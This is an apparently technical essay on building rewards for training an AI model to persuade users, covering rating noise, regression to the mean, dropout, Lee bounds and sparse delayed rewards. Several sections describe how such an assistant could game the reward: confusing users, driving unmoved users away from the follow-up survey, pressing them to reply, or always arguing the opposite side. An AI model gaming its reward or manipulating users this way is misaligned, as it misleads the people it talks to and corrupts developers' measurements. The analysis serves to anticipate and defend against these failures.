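Moore and colleagues built a similar payment into their research platform. Its instructions offer human persuaders $1 for every 20 points they move someone in the assigned direction, up to $5. But the study has no results on how people behave under this offer, because GPT-5 persuaded the human participants, and language models or a fixed script did the persuading in the simulated conversations. If the platform pays only for complete steps of 20 points, a persuader who moves someone from 30 to 49 earns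 nothing, while one who moves them to 50 earns a dollar. A persuader close to the next step would then have a strong reason to press for one more point. A reward that rises smoothly with the change would not make that point worth so much more than the others.

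## Allowing for noise in people's answers

The reward formulas treat both of a user's ratings as exact. But people often rate the same statement differently on two occasions, and a developer needs to know how large these differences are before deciding how much weight to give the rent-cap user's rise from 30 to 40.

### Why people don't repeat their answers

Some of the variation comes from the act of rating. m-Path's *How do you assess the reliability of single-item ratings in ESM / EMA?* describes a study in which 91 people rated their emotions on sliders from 0 to 100, ten times a day for a week. Each survey repeated one question within seconds, too soon for the emotion to have changed, but the ratings still showed substantial error.

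A further problem with beliefs is that people may not have a settled view to report. Someone who has never estimated the effect of rent caps has to do so on the spot. On Monday they may think of a landlord who sold up, and on Tuesday of a cousin with a cheap flat, so their answers may differ.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, measured how much this matters for single statements. In two experiments, 388 and 532 Americans rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. About half saw a correction after each first rating, and the rest formed a control group. In the first experiment, 24% of the control group, on an average claim, raised their rating by at least 2 points, although nobody had argued for it. (The text on the second experiment gives a similar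 figure but seems to have swapped the two groups.)

Among people who saw the correction, only 13% raised their rating that much. Without a control group, a researcher might conclude that the correction had backfired for those 13%. Researchers have long debated these backfire effects, but Swire-Thompson and colleagues found no claim whose rating rose more often after a correction than in the control group. Apparent backfires were most common on the claims that people rated least consistently. A reward based on single conversations could lead to the same mistake, because it would penalize a sound explanation whenever the user's second rating happened to go the wrong way.

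### How consistent single answers are

The *retest correlation*, r, measures how closely people's answers to the same question agree on two occasions when nothing has changed their minds. When r is 1, the first answers predict the second ones perfectly, and when r is 0, they don't help predict them at all.

*Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* (Antoun and Cernat, 2026) used two decades of household surveys from seven countries to separate random error from real change. It estimated a reliability of about 0.94 for factual questions, such as household size, and 0.77 for self-assessments, such as satisfaction with life. It also cites earlier work on an American survey that found 0.66 to 0.68 for non-factual questions. Reliability equals the retest correlation if nobody's view changes and nobody remembers their first answer. A rating of the rent-cap statement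 is a judgement, so its reliability is probably closer to that of self-assessments than to that of factual questions.

Some belief statements have much lower retest correlations. Swire-Thompson and colleagues deliberately included claims with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, so they enlarged their samples. Less familiar claims tended to have lower correlations. One unfamiliar claim was that Marmite, a British yeast spread, consists mainly of meat, and few Americans will have a firm opinion on that. A developer should therefore expect noisier answers on statements that users have never considered.

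Much higher figures usually come from averaging several questions. In *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories*, Williams, Ling and colleagues (2024) asked 498 Australians and New Zealanders about ten conspiracy theories every month for six months. The average of the ten answers was very stable, with a correlation of 0.91 within each person. Most participants rejected most of the theories, and the answers of those who believed more also varied more. People who always choose the lowest option look perfectly consistent.

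The calculations below start from r = 0.8, which is slightly optimistic for a single statement.

### What one user's ten points are worth

*Reliability for single item measures*, a guide from Utrecht University, treats each answer as a stable part plus random error. Suppose the stable part doesn't change between the two answers. Let SD be the standard deviation of users' ratings, a measure of how widely they spread around the average, and assume it is the same both times. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so the measured change has variance

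SD² + SD² − 2r·SD² = 2·SD²(1 − r)

and a standard deviation of

SD × √(2(1 − r))

With an SD of 25 points and r = 0.8, this comes to 15.8 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one user in four will show a rise of 10 points or more without having changed their mind.

Real changes are probably smaller than this noise. If they have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 25, compared with 250 for the noise. Real changes then account for only 25/275, or about 9%, of the variance in measured change. If real changes average zero and a user's rating goes from 30 to 40, the best estimate is that their belief rose by about 1 point. The estimate would be higher if the assistant persuades people on average, but the individual rating would still add little to it.

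### How many answers it takes to compare two assistants

Random errors partly cancel when a developer averages over many users. Suppose one version of an assistant moves people 2 points further than another. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, needs this many users for each version:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 250 / 2² ≈ 980

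The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The 250 is the variance of the noise. If real changes also vary between users with a standard deviation of 5, the required number rises to about 1,080.

Waiting before asking the follow-up question greatly increases the number of answers needed, because the effect fades and the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected. If both versions keep a share s of their effect, the developer needs 980/s² answers for each. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, the 2-point difference would shrink to between 0.72 and 0.84 points, and the developer would need 5,600 to 7,600 answers per version. In the later study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, which would require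 roughly 44,000 answers per version.

These numbers are right only if r stays at 0.8 during the wait. Williams and colleagues describe a Polish study of beliefs about COVID-19 in which correlations were slightly lower between surveys that were further apart. If r fell to 0.7, the developer would need 50% more answers. But if one version's effect fades faster than the other's, the gap between them may widen, and the developer would need fewer answers.

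### How confusion can pay

If a reward measures movement in a chosen direction, upward and downward errors in people's answers cancel on average. If it measures the size of the change regardless of direction, they don't cancel. When errors follow a bell curve, their average size is about 0.8 times the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of about 15.8 points, a conversation that changes nobody's mind therefore still receives an average reward of 12.6 points.

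The assistant can increase this amount by making people less sure of their answers. At r = 0.8, the random error in each answer has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The table compares a muddled conversation that doubles this error in the follow-up answer with a conversation that raises every user's belief by 10 points.

| Effect of the conversation | Average reward for a rise | Average reward for size of change |
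|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.6 |
| Every user's belief rises by 10 points | 10 | 15.1 |
| No belief changes, but the error in the follow-up answer doubles | 0 | 19.9 |

Under the second reward, confusing people earns more than persuading them. Training would favour contradictory evidence and arguments that nobody can follow.

If the assistant is rewarded for raising a user's answer, it can also earn reward by confusing users who treat the middle of the slider as "I don't know". A user who goes from 30 to 50 for this reason appears to have moved 20 points towards the assistant's side. A separate "I don't know" box would help the developer identify some of these users. A reward for accuracy works better here, because random error moves answers away from the truth more than towards it. Doubling the error in the follow-up answer would lower this reward by about 0.04 on average.

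### Replacing the assumed numbers

Recent experiments on AI persuasion suggest that an SD of 25 is slightly low. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 people rated from 0 to 10 whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Their ratings before the conversation had an SD of 2.68, equivalent to 26.8 on a 100-point scale. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an SD of 27.4 for a single question about support for a policy, answered on a slider from 0 to 100.

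The next table repeats the calculations with this last figure and two of the reliability estimates for non-factual questions.

| | SD 25, r = 0.8 | SD 27.4, r = 0.77 | SD 27.4, r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of measured change if nobody's belief changes | 15.8 | 18.6 | 22.3 |
| Real share of the variance, if real changes have an SD of 5 | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Average size of change from noise alone | 12.6 | 14.8 | 17.8 |
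| Answers per version to detect a 2-point difference | 980 | 1,360 | 1,950 |

The spread and the correlations come from different surveys on different subjects, so the last two columns are still guesses, though better ones than the first. One comparison with people's beliefs about policies comes from *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), where participants said how hypothetical new evidence would affect their opinions on healthcare, surveillance and zoning, then answered the same questions 14 days later. Their answers differed by an average of 0.68 steps on a five-point scale, or about 17 points out of 100. This is close to the 17.8 in the last column, but it comes from only 13 people.

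Developers should measure both quantities on their own statements, because r also depends on how much users disagree with each other. If everyone rates a statement between 70 and 80, an error of a few points is enough to change how users rank relative to each other, and r will be low even though each person's answers are fairly steady.

### Users who start far from the average

Noise affects some users' scores more predictably than others'. Suppose users rate the rent-cap statement at 50 on average, and r is 0.8. A rating of 30 is unusually low, and part of the reason is probably a downward error that won't happen again. The expected second answer, if the user's belief doesn't change, is

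50 + 0.8 × (30 − 50) = 34

This tendency of extreme answers to be followed by less extreme ones is called *regression to the mean*. It gives the assistant 4 unearned points for the user who starts at 30. A user who starts at 90 should answer 82 the second time, which takes 8 points away from the assistant. So the reward overstates the assistant's success with users who began as sceptics and understates it with users who already agreed.

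When the assistant always argues against the user's first answer, the points it gains from regression to the mean add up across users. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used this design and scored every change in the direction the AI was arguing for. With the assumed SD and r, users in such a design would move about 4 points towards the AI's side on average without being persuaded. This doesn't undermine the study's comparison between models that participants believed came from different countries, because regression affects all the groups alike. In training, though, regression would reward the assistant for taking the opposite side, whatever it said.

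The ends of the scale cause a different error. A user who starts at 95 can gain only 5 points. This *ceiling* would remain even if people answered without random error, whereas regression to the mean would disappear. Similarly, a floor at the bottom of the scale limits how far an assistant arguing against the statement can lower a user's rating.

The top of the scale mostly limits the reward for conversations with people who already nearly agree. This matters when the statement is true but the user believes it for a bad reason, because the assistant could give them a good reason and still get almost no reward. The limits of the scale also make errors lopsided. Someone whose settled view is 97 out of 100 can err downwards by 20 points, but upwards by only 3.

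Swire-Thompson and colleagues reduced ceiling effects by counting how many people rose by at least 2 points, so a rise from 8 to 10 counted the same as one from 3 to 10. Used as a reward, this measure would discard most of the information about how far each user moved, and someone who starts at 9 still couldn't rise by 2. The developer could instead score only users whose baseline answer lies between 10 and 90. That removes the worst cases, but the assistant then gets no training in talking with people who are nearly certain.

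### What the baseline answer saves

Asking for a baseline answer is the easiest way to reduce noise. Jordan and colleagues cite an estimate by Clifford and colleagues that an experiment needs around 1,000 respondents to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations if it measures belief only afterwards. With a baseline question, it needs about 200 to 600, depending on how strongly the two answers correlate.

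Jordan and colleagues found that a baseline reduced the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in an estimated effect, by a median of 49% across 18 comparisons. Nine of these comparisons were between separate groups of people, as a test of two assistants would be. In those nine, the reduction ranged from 31% to 48%. The median was 41%, which improves precision about as much as nearly tripling the number of respondents.

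Reductions of this size imply correlations between roughly 0.72 and 0.85. These correlations come from answers to single policy questions, so they offer some support for assuming 0.8. But the respondents answered twice within one short survey and could remember their first answer, so the correlation over a week may well be lower.

Scoring each user against a predicted follow-up answer, as described in the previous section, uses the baseline more efficiently than subtracting it. For the user who went from 30 to 40, the prediction is 34, so the adjusted change is 6 points. This removes the average effect of regression to the mean and reduces the variance from 2·SD²(1 − r) to SD²(1 − r²). The table shows how many answers each version of the assistant then needs for a 2-point difference, with an SD of 25.

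| How the developer uses the answers | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up answer only | 2,450 | 2,450 |
| Follow-up minus baseline | 980 | 2,450 |
| Follow-up adjusted for baseline | 880 | 1,840 |

At r = 0.5, subtracting the baseline doesn't reduce noise, because it removes the stable differences between users but adds an equal amount of error from the first answer. Adjusting for the baseline still helps, but it makes little difference to an individual reward. At r = 0.8, it reduces the noise in one user's score from 15.8 points with subtraction to 15.0.

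A baseline requires asking each user one more question and may make the measured effect somewhat smaller. Adjusting for noise requires data on how unpersuaded people's answers change from each starting point, and a straight-line prediction will be least accurate near the ends of the scale.

### Asking more questions

Asking several questions about the same belief gives a steadier result than asking one, as long as their errors are partly independent. Swire-Thompson and colleagues recommend using several questions, and their earlier review found that 81% of reported backfire effects came from single questions. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated a study that had reported a backfire effect, and replaced that study's single questions with sets of questions for the same reason.

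*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* measured attitudes with three sliders, and their average had a reliability of 0.90 before the conversation. Under the usual assumptions, one slider alone would have a reliability of about 0.75. With the standard deviations in that study, a developer would need about 1,480 answers per version to detect a 2-point difference with one slider, and about 520 with all three.

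The real saving would be smaller, because the figure of 0.90 measures how well the three answers agree in a single sitting. It doesn't include day-to-day changes that affect all three. For example, if the rent-cap user has just argued with their landlord, all three ratings may fall together.

Asking three questions twice also means each user gives six answers instead of two, and tired users click carelessly or give up. The three questions should not include the paraphrase or the consequence item, because those can't serve as an independent check on the meaning of "rent caps" once they count towards the reward.

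A finer answer scale is less certain to help. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, compared 96 attitude questions and found that those with more response options tended to be more reliable. But Antoun and Cernat cite later research in which attitude questions with fewer options did better. The 0-to-100 line is convenient for calculating a reward, but people may not be able to distinguish a hundred levels of agreement.

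### What a control group and averaging add

The control group's two answers give a direct estimate of the retest correlation over the same delay and on the same statements. With 200 control users, the standard error for a correlation of 0.8 is about 0.025. The baseline adjustment uses the same answers.

A control group doesn't make any individual answer less noisy. Subtracting its average change can add a little noise, because that average is an estimate. With 100 control users and the assumed SD and r, its standard error is 1.6 points, nearly as large as the 2-point difference between the two assistants. The main drawback is that a control group needs its own users. In *The AI's Poker Face*, 164 of the 616 participants were in the control group. An assistant's developer would have to ask a similar group of users to answer questions about rent caps twice, and either withhold the conversation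 they came for or postpone it until after the second form.

Averaging over many users reduces random error from every source. The noise in the measured change is 15.8 points for one conversation, but 1.6 points for the average of 100. This average can show that a new version of the assistant works better than the old one, but the developer still can't tell which of the 100 conversations changed someone's mind.

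## Handling users who do not answer

The averages in the previous section assume that every user answers both questions, but many won't. Suppose the rent-cap user rates the fixed statement at 30, talks to the assistant for ten minutes and never opens the follow-up form. The developer can't measure the change in belief but still needs a rule for how to reward the conversation. The assistant can exploit all the obvious rules.

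### Where users drop out

A user can refuse the baseline question, leave during the conversation, or ignore the follow-up question. *Attrition* is the loss of users between the baseline and the follow-up, so it covers the last two.

A refusal comes before the assistant has written anything, so the assistant can't cause it in that conversation. But refusals limit the training data to people willing to fill in forms. They would do more harm if the assistant knew about them, because training could then teach it to treat users differently when their ratings don't count, so the survey system should hide refusals from the assistant, as it hides ratings. The developer should also watch refusals among returning users, since someone who disliked last week's conversation may skip this week's form.

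When a user leaves mid-conversation, it is often unclear whether they lost patience, found what they came for or were interrupted. In an online experiment, someone who closes the page usually misses the final questions. An assistant's developer can still reach users who leave early, because the survey system sends the follow-up form at a preset time, regardless of how the conversation ended.

Users who ignore the follow-up may have had long conversations with the assistant, and long conversations give it the most opportunity to affect whether they reply.

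### How silence distorts the reward

Suppose 100 users talk to an assistant. It changes the beliefs of 50 users by 10 points each and annoys the other 50, whose beliefs don't change. The true average change is 5 points. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second reply to the follow-up question, the developer receives 30 replies that show a 10-point change and 10 replies that show no change, which average 7.5 points.

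Duan, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Online Survey Framework*, give a general formula for this error, based on their work on surveys at LinkedIn. If a share r of people respond, the true average differs from the respondents' average by

(1 − r)(μₙ − μᵣ)

where μᵣ is the average among respondents and μₙ the average among everyone else. In the example, r is 0.4 and the 60 silent users moved by 3.3 points on average, so the formula gives 0.6 × (3.3 − 7.5), or −2.5. The error is larger when more people are silent and when they differ more from those who reply.

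If the developer instead scores silence as no change, the average is 300/100, or 3 points, which is too low. The next table shows how an assistant could raise its score under either rule without changing any more beliefs.

| What the assistant does | True average | Average of the replies | Average if silence counts as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as described above | 5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Annoys the unmoved users until none of them reply | 5 | 10 | 3 |
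| Gets 90% of the moved users to reply | 5 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

If the developer leaves out conversations without a follow-up answer, those conversations have no effect on training, as if they had scored their group's average. Suppose that average is 7.5 and a user's belief doesn't change, which scores 0. The conversation falls 7.5 points below average if the user answers the follow-up, but has no penalty if the user ignores it. Training would therefore favour anything that discourages such users from answering, such as long, evasive replies that wear them out.

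If silence counts as zero, a user who moved 10 points in the right direction adds 10 points only if they reply, so the assistant gains by pressing users to reply. The rule against mentioning surveys stops it from asking outright, but it is much harder to forbid the assistant from being so charming that users feel obliged to reply. Counting silence as zero also hides harm, because a user who moved 10 points the wrong way scores −10 if they reply and zero if they don't.

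The example assumes that annoyed users reply less often, but the evidence on this is mixed. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), some people said they stop giving an AI feedback after it repeatedly gets basic things wrong, or abandon the task if it isn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. However, they meant comments typed to the AI during a task, not survey forms. Duan and colleagues warn of the opposite pattern, in which users who dislike a redesigned product are more likely to answer a survey about it, which would make the average reply too low. A developer can look for either pattern by comparing reply rates after conversations with and without signs of irritation in the transcript.

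### Who left the conspiracy experiments

Costello, Rabb and colleagues report unusually detailed attrition figures for their experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings. They instructed their models to persuade but did not train them on the ratings, so the models were not rewarded for causing participants to drop out. The table shows how many participants in each group dropped out before the final questions.

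| Group | Trump experiment | Kirk experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation against the conspiracy belief | 32 | 28 |
| Conversation about cats and dogs | 3 | 12 |
| List of facts | 0 | 3 |

The counts exaggerate the differences, because the first group had twice as many people as either of the others. Among participants who held a conspiratorial view in the Trump experiment, 10.2% of those assigned to the debunking conversation gave no final rating, compared with 2.3% of those assigned to talk about cats and dogs. In the Kirk experiment, the figures were 2.8% and 3.5%. The debunking conversation seems to have driven some people away in the Trump experiment but not in the Kirk experiment. The Kirk experiment used a newer model and different instructions and concerned a different event, so it is hard to say why the results differed.

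People who dropped out of the Trump experiment had reported slightly higher trust in AI than those who stayed, although one might expect people who distrust AI to leave first.

The researchers later invited participants to another survey. Of the people who had held a conspiratorial view, 58% came back two months after the Trump experiment, and 872 of 1,042 (84%) came back about a month after the Kirk experiment. These surveys asked about a second attempt on Trump's life, the church attack in Michigan and, in the Kirk follow-up, general conspiracy theories, rather than repeating the original statements. The return rates still show how many people were willing to answer again.

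People who came back had tended to move further initially. In the Trump experiment, the immediate effect on participants' own stated belief was 9.1 points among those who later returned and 4.6 among those who didn't. The effect among everyone who had given a final rating was 7.5 points, so an estimate based only on returners would have been more than a fifth too high. The gap was smaller in the Kirk experiment, at 7.5 points against 6.4. Neither gap was statistically significant. The researchers ran eight tests for this kind of selection, and only one was significant, on the cover-up question in the Kirk experiment. The results weakly suggest the pattern in the invented example but don't establish it.

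### Setting missing answers to the baseline

Costello, Rabb and colleagues counted participants who quit partway as unchanged, using the baseline rating in place of the missing final one. The same rule gave 3 points in the example.

Counting people who leave as unchanged does little harm when few of them leave. If a conversation moves everyone by 10 points and 10% of them quit before answering, the average comes out at 9. The rule can overstate the treatment's effect if people left because the argument had made them more certain of their theory, though researchers often regard it as cautious because it assumes the treatment had no effect on those who left.

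The researchers couldn't use this method for the later surveys because nobody had rated the church attack before it happened, so there was no earlier answer to copy. A developer who repeats the fixed statement always has an earlier answer and can use the method. But with 60% of users silent, it cut the average in the example from 5 to 3, and it gives the assistant a reason to press users for replies.

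### Lee bounds

Attrition is most harmful when it depends on the treatment, as *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) points out. Researchers in this situation often use *Lee bounds*, a method the economist David Lee published in 2009. The bounds are the smallest and largest effects consistent with the answers, under one assumption about who left. The calculation below applies them to participants' own beliefs in the Trump experiment.

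1. Find the share of each group that gave a final rating. It was 89.8% for the debunking conversation and 97.7% for the conversation about cats and dogs.
2. Work out how much of the better-retained group is surplus. Here it is 1 − 0.898/0.977, or 8.1%. The method assumes that these people would have quit if they had been in the debunking group.
3. Nobody knows which people they are, so remove the 8.1% of the control group with the *highest* belief ratings. This lowers the control average and gives the smallest effect, a reduction of 7.5 points.
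4. Put those ratings back and remove the *lowest* 8.1% instead. This gives the largest effect, 12.0 points.

Without trimming, the groups differed by 9.1 points. The bounds of 7.5 and 12.0 apply to people who would have answered in either group, whom *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) calls *always-responders*. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to 2.8–16.6 points. If the assumption holds, selective dropout can't account for all of the effect.

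The assumption, called *monotonicity*, is that the treatment affects people's willingness to answer in only one direction. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) writes it as S(1) ≥ S(0), where S(1) is 1 if we would observe a person's answer with the treatment and 0 if we wouldn't, and S(0) is the same without the treatment. In the Trump experiment the inequality is reversed, S(1) ≤ S(0), so everyone who stays for the debunking conversation must be someone who would also have stayed for the chat about pets. The assumption fails if some people would quit the chat about pets because it bores them but stay for the debunking conversation because assassinations interest them.

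In the Kirk experiment, the debunking group kept slightly more people than the control chat, so the researchers trimmed the debunking group. This meant assuming that debunking only kept people in the study, whereas in the first experiment they had assumed that it only drove people out. The trimming made little difference because the groups' retention rates differed by less than one percentage point. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that it is sometimes unclear whether this kind of assumption holds, and that researchers often find the bounds too wide to be informative even when it does.

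These bounds can also be too wide for comparing two versions of an assistant. Suppose 40% of users reply after talking to one version and 38% after talking to the other. The method removes 5% of the first version's answers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 15.8 points, as assumed in the previous section, this shifts the first version's average by 1.7 points up or down, almost as much as the 2-point difference the developer wants to detect. If the reply rates are 40% and 30%, the shift is 6.7 points.

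Lee bounds apply to groups, so they can't provide a reward for a single conversation. A developer can use them to check whether one version still beats another in the worst case.

### Weighting by the chance of returning

Weighting lets people who answered stand in for similar people who didn't. If someone had an 80% chance of returning, their answer counts 1.25 times (1/0.8). If they had a 50% chance, it counts twice.

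Costello, Rabb and colleagues estimated each person's chance of returning for the later surveys from their ratings before and after the conversation and their age, education, party, belief in God and trust in AI. They did this separately for the debunking group and for the two comparison groups combined. They then repeated their analyses of the later surveys with weights based on these estimates.

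Before weighting for participants who did not return, the Kirk debunking conversation appeared to have lowered belief in general conspiracy theories by 3.3 points a month later, which was just statistically significant. After weighting, the reduction was 2.3 points and no longer significant (95% confidence interval from a reduction of 5.6 points to an increase of 0.9). Because the unweighted result was only just significant, losing 16% of the participants was enough to make the finding depend on how the researchers handled the loss. The estimate also depended on what they used to predict who would return, and was a reduction of 2.9 points when they used only the belief ratings.

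Weighting hardly changed the results of the Trump follow-up, even though 42% of the participants were missing. The return rate alone therefore doesn't show how serious a problem the missing answers are.

Weighting can only correct for characteristics that the researchers measured. Suppose the developer in the 100-user example knows who was annoyed. Each of the 30 replies from moved users gets a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and each of the 10 from annoyed users gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The weighted average is 5. But if the developer knows only users' ages, and people of all ages are equally likely to reply, every reply gets the same weight and the average stays at 7.5.

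There may also be no respondents who can represent some of the missing people. None of the 27 believers who quit partway through the Trump experiment came back for the later survey.

TikTok already uses this kind of weighting in training, although for recommending videos. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes short surveys that appear among the videos and ask, for instance, whether the user liked what they saw. One model predicts how likely a user is to answer, largely from how often they have answered before. The engineers weight each answer by the inverse of that probability when they train a second model, which predicts what users would say and helps to rank videos. After the launch, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the weighting contributed.

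In a training reward, weighting can keep the assistant from gaining by driving users away or coaxing them back. The developer multiplies the difference between each conversation's reward and the average reward by 1/p, where p is the user's chance of replying. If the assistant halves that chance, half as many answers arrive but each counts twice as much, so the two effects cancel on average. This works only if the estimate of p takes the conversation itself into account, because the developer can't tell from a user's age and past habits that the assistant has just annoyed them. The developer also has to estimate p again as the assistant changes.

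Large weights also magnify noise. If an annoyed user's answer counts five times, a careless click by that user also counts five times. In the two conspiracy follow-ups, the largest weights were only 2.15 and 3.32. At a reply rate of 0.6%, the typical weight would be about 167.

### Paid panels and ordinary users

A reply rate of 0.6% is realistic, since Duan and colleagues found roughly that rate for a survey inside LinkedIn's mobile apps. In the United States, 0.96% of members who were actively looking for a job responded, compared with 0.16% of those who weren't. The active job seekers also rated the app 22 points higher on a scale from −100 to 100. When the researchers weighted the answers by job-seeking status and activity, the American score fell by 6.5 points, about twice its margin of error.

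Chatbot users can be almost as hard to reach. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning*, emailed a survey to people who had registered for Ash, a mental health assistant. Of the 5,879 active users contacted, 4.5% completed it. Of the 15,270 people who had used Ash at most once, only 0.7% did, even though the reminders offered them a $10 gift card.

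Among respondents with a chronic illness, 61% of the active users said their mental health had improved over six months, compared with 34% of the others. Ash may have helped, but active users who felt better may also have been more likely to answer an email from the company that makes it. The survey can't show which explanation is right, or whether both are. Three of the four researchers work for the company.

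Users rarely give feedback, even when it takes only one click. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, for nine weeks. They clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in about 2% of their conversations.

Paid participants are far more reliable, though this varies by task. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and MIT recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT daily for 28 days and answer regular questionnaires. Only 981 finished, despite a $100 payment. OpenAI also offered ordinary ChatGPT users a voluntary pop-up survey and received 4,076 responses, but cautioned that people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't.

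| People asked | Task | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members from the Kirk experiment | Another survey about a month later | 84% |
| Panel members from the Trump experiment | Another survey two months later | 58% |
| Panel members in the ChatGPT trial | 28 days of use and questionnaires | 39% |
| Active users of Ash | One emailed survey | 4.5% |
| People who had barely used Ash | One emailed survey | 0.7% |
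| LinkedIn members | One survey in the app | about 0.6% |

The top and bottom of this table aren't strictly comparable, because the panel members had already agreed to take part in a study, while most of the ordinary users had never answered a survey about the product. A user who has just filled in a baseline form will probably answer a follow-up more often than a LinkedIn member answers an unexpected survey, but a developer would have to measure how much more often.

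Companies also limit how often they survey people. *HaTS* (Müller and Sedley, 2014) described Google's practice of waiting 12 weeks after inviting a user to a survey inside its products before inviting them again, so that at most about 8% of users could receive an invitation in any week. LinkedIn waits at least 30 days between email surveys. Duan and colleagues found that surveys caused a short-term drop in business metrics, which disappeared if the company left enough time between surveys. A rule like this would block a follow-up question a week after the baseline, so the developer has to count the baseline and follow-up as one survey and start the waiting period after the follow-up.

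Paying ordinary users could bring in more answers, but the payment must be the same whatever they answer. A paid panel loses fewer people and is easier to run, but training only on a panel could produce an assistant that suits patient people with no question of their own. It makes more sense to take most rewards from ordinary users and keep a small panel as a check on them.

### When to withhold a reward

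The developer should decide what to do about missing answers before training begins. The following rules seem reasonable.

- If the user skipped the baseline question, withhold the reward, even if they answer the follow-up.
- If the user left early but answered the follow-up, give the usual reward. Otherwise the assistant could escape a bad score by driving people out of the conversation.
- If no follow-up answer arrives by a deadline set in advance, withhold the reward. Don't record a zero, and don't count concessions from the transcript instead. Weight the answers that do arrive by the inverse of the estimated chance of a reply.
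- If the assistant brought up the survey or pressed the user for a rating, give the conversation the lowest reward in its group, whether or not the user replied. Leaving it out would treat it as average.
- If a new version of the assistant has a clearly different reply rate from an older one, withhold the rewards for the whole batch until someone has found out why.

The last rule requires the developer to assign users to the two versions at random and send them identical invitations. Müller and Sedley note that bias from missing answers matters less when it affects both sides of a comparison equally. But small differences in reply rates are hard to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 38%, the developer would need to invite about 9,300 users per version.

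Two versions of the assistant can have the same reply rate but get replies from different users. Suppose training changes the assistant so that 70% of the moved users and 10% of the annoyed ones reply, instead of 60% and 20%. The overall rate is still 40%, but the average of the replies rises from 7.5 to 8.75 points without any further change in belief. Lee bounds would not correct for this. They would trim nothing because the overall rates are equal, and they assume that the new version does not make some people more likely to reply and others less likely, as it does here. If nearly all members of the paid panel answer and the new version moves them no further than the old one did, the developer should suspect that the gain among ordinary users came from a change in who replied.

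## Training when rewards are few and late

If the developer gives no reward when an answer is missing, most conversations have none. The remaining rewards arrive days or weeks late, and each is a single number for everything the assistant wrote.

### How few rewards remain

Suppose users have 100,000 conversations with the assistant, and the developer invites a random 5% of them to take the survey.

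| Stage | Share who get this far | Conversations left |
|---|---|---|
| Invited to the survey | 5% | 5,000 |
| Answered the baseline question | 60% of those invited | 3,000 |
| Answered the follow-up question | 30% of those who gave a baseline | 900 |

*Reward density* is the share of a model's output that gets a reward of its own. Here, fewer than one conversation in a hundred gets one.

Reinforcement learning usually needs far more. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a Meta assistant for roughly 10,000 steps of 128 prompts each, or about 1.28 million prompts. At the rate in the table, getting a completed survey for each prompt would have taken about 142 million conversations. The training also compared four candidate replies to every prompt, whereas a real user can react to only one.

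### Which reply deserves the credit?

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which parts of a model's output produced the result. Suppose the assistant's third reply explains a housing study clearly, its sixth nags the rent-cap user to agree, and the user's rating rises by 10 points. Zhang (2026) explains in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, that common algorithms give every token (a word or part of a word) the same credit. Training therefore reinforces the nagging as strongly as the explanation.

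If nagging doesn't help, conversations that contain it will score no higher on average than others. The algorithm can eventually stop favouring it, but only after many rewards. A developer might try to speed up learning by guessing which reply mattered most. However, *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) found that, in training on tasks where a program checks the final result, spreading the final reward evenly over an agent's turns worked better than using rules of thumb to concentrate it on a few. Persuasion is a different task, but equal credit seems a sensible default when the developer has no further information.

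With a simulated user, the trainer can measure the effect of every reply. *EIBench* (2026) trains models to manage a simulated user's emotions and rewards each turn according to the change in the user's recorded state. Asking a real user for a rating after every reply would interrupt the conversation and encourage them to keep their later answers consistent with their earlier ones.

More transcripts don't necessarily solve the problem either. Zhang proves that text alone can fail to show even whether an action helped or hurt. In a version of Zhang's example adapted to rent caps, the assistant has private notes about its users and gives patient people a long explanation and hurried people a short one. The users' messages look the same, and everyone's rating rises by 10 points. It may be that the long explanation would work on everybody and the short one only on hurried people, or that the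 short one would work on everybody and the long one only on patient people. The transcripts and ratings would be identical in both cases.

The developer can test whether long or short replies work better by having the system choose between them at random, then comparing users' follow-up answers. With the noise assumed earlier, detecting a 1-point difference would take about 3,900 answers for each kind of reply. At 900 answers per 100,000 conversations, collecting them would take about 870,000 conversations.

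### What the delay adds

The assistant may also change while the developer waits for answers, so the rewards may apply to text the current version would no longer write. Training algorithms can correct for this by weighting old text according to how likely the current version is to produce it, compared with the version that wrote it. These weights can become extreme for long texts. If the current version is just 0.1% more likely than the earlier one to choose each of 2,000 tokens, it is more than seven times as likely to write the whole passage.

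The developer can instead leave the assistant unchanged until the answers arrive. With a one-week delay, that allows at most 52 updates a year.

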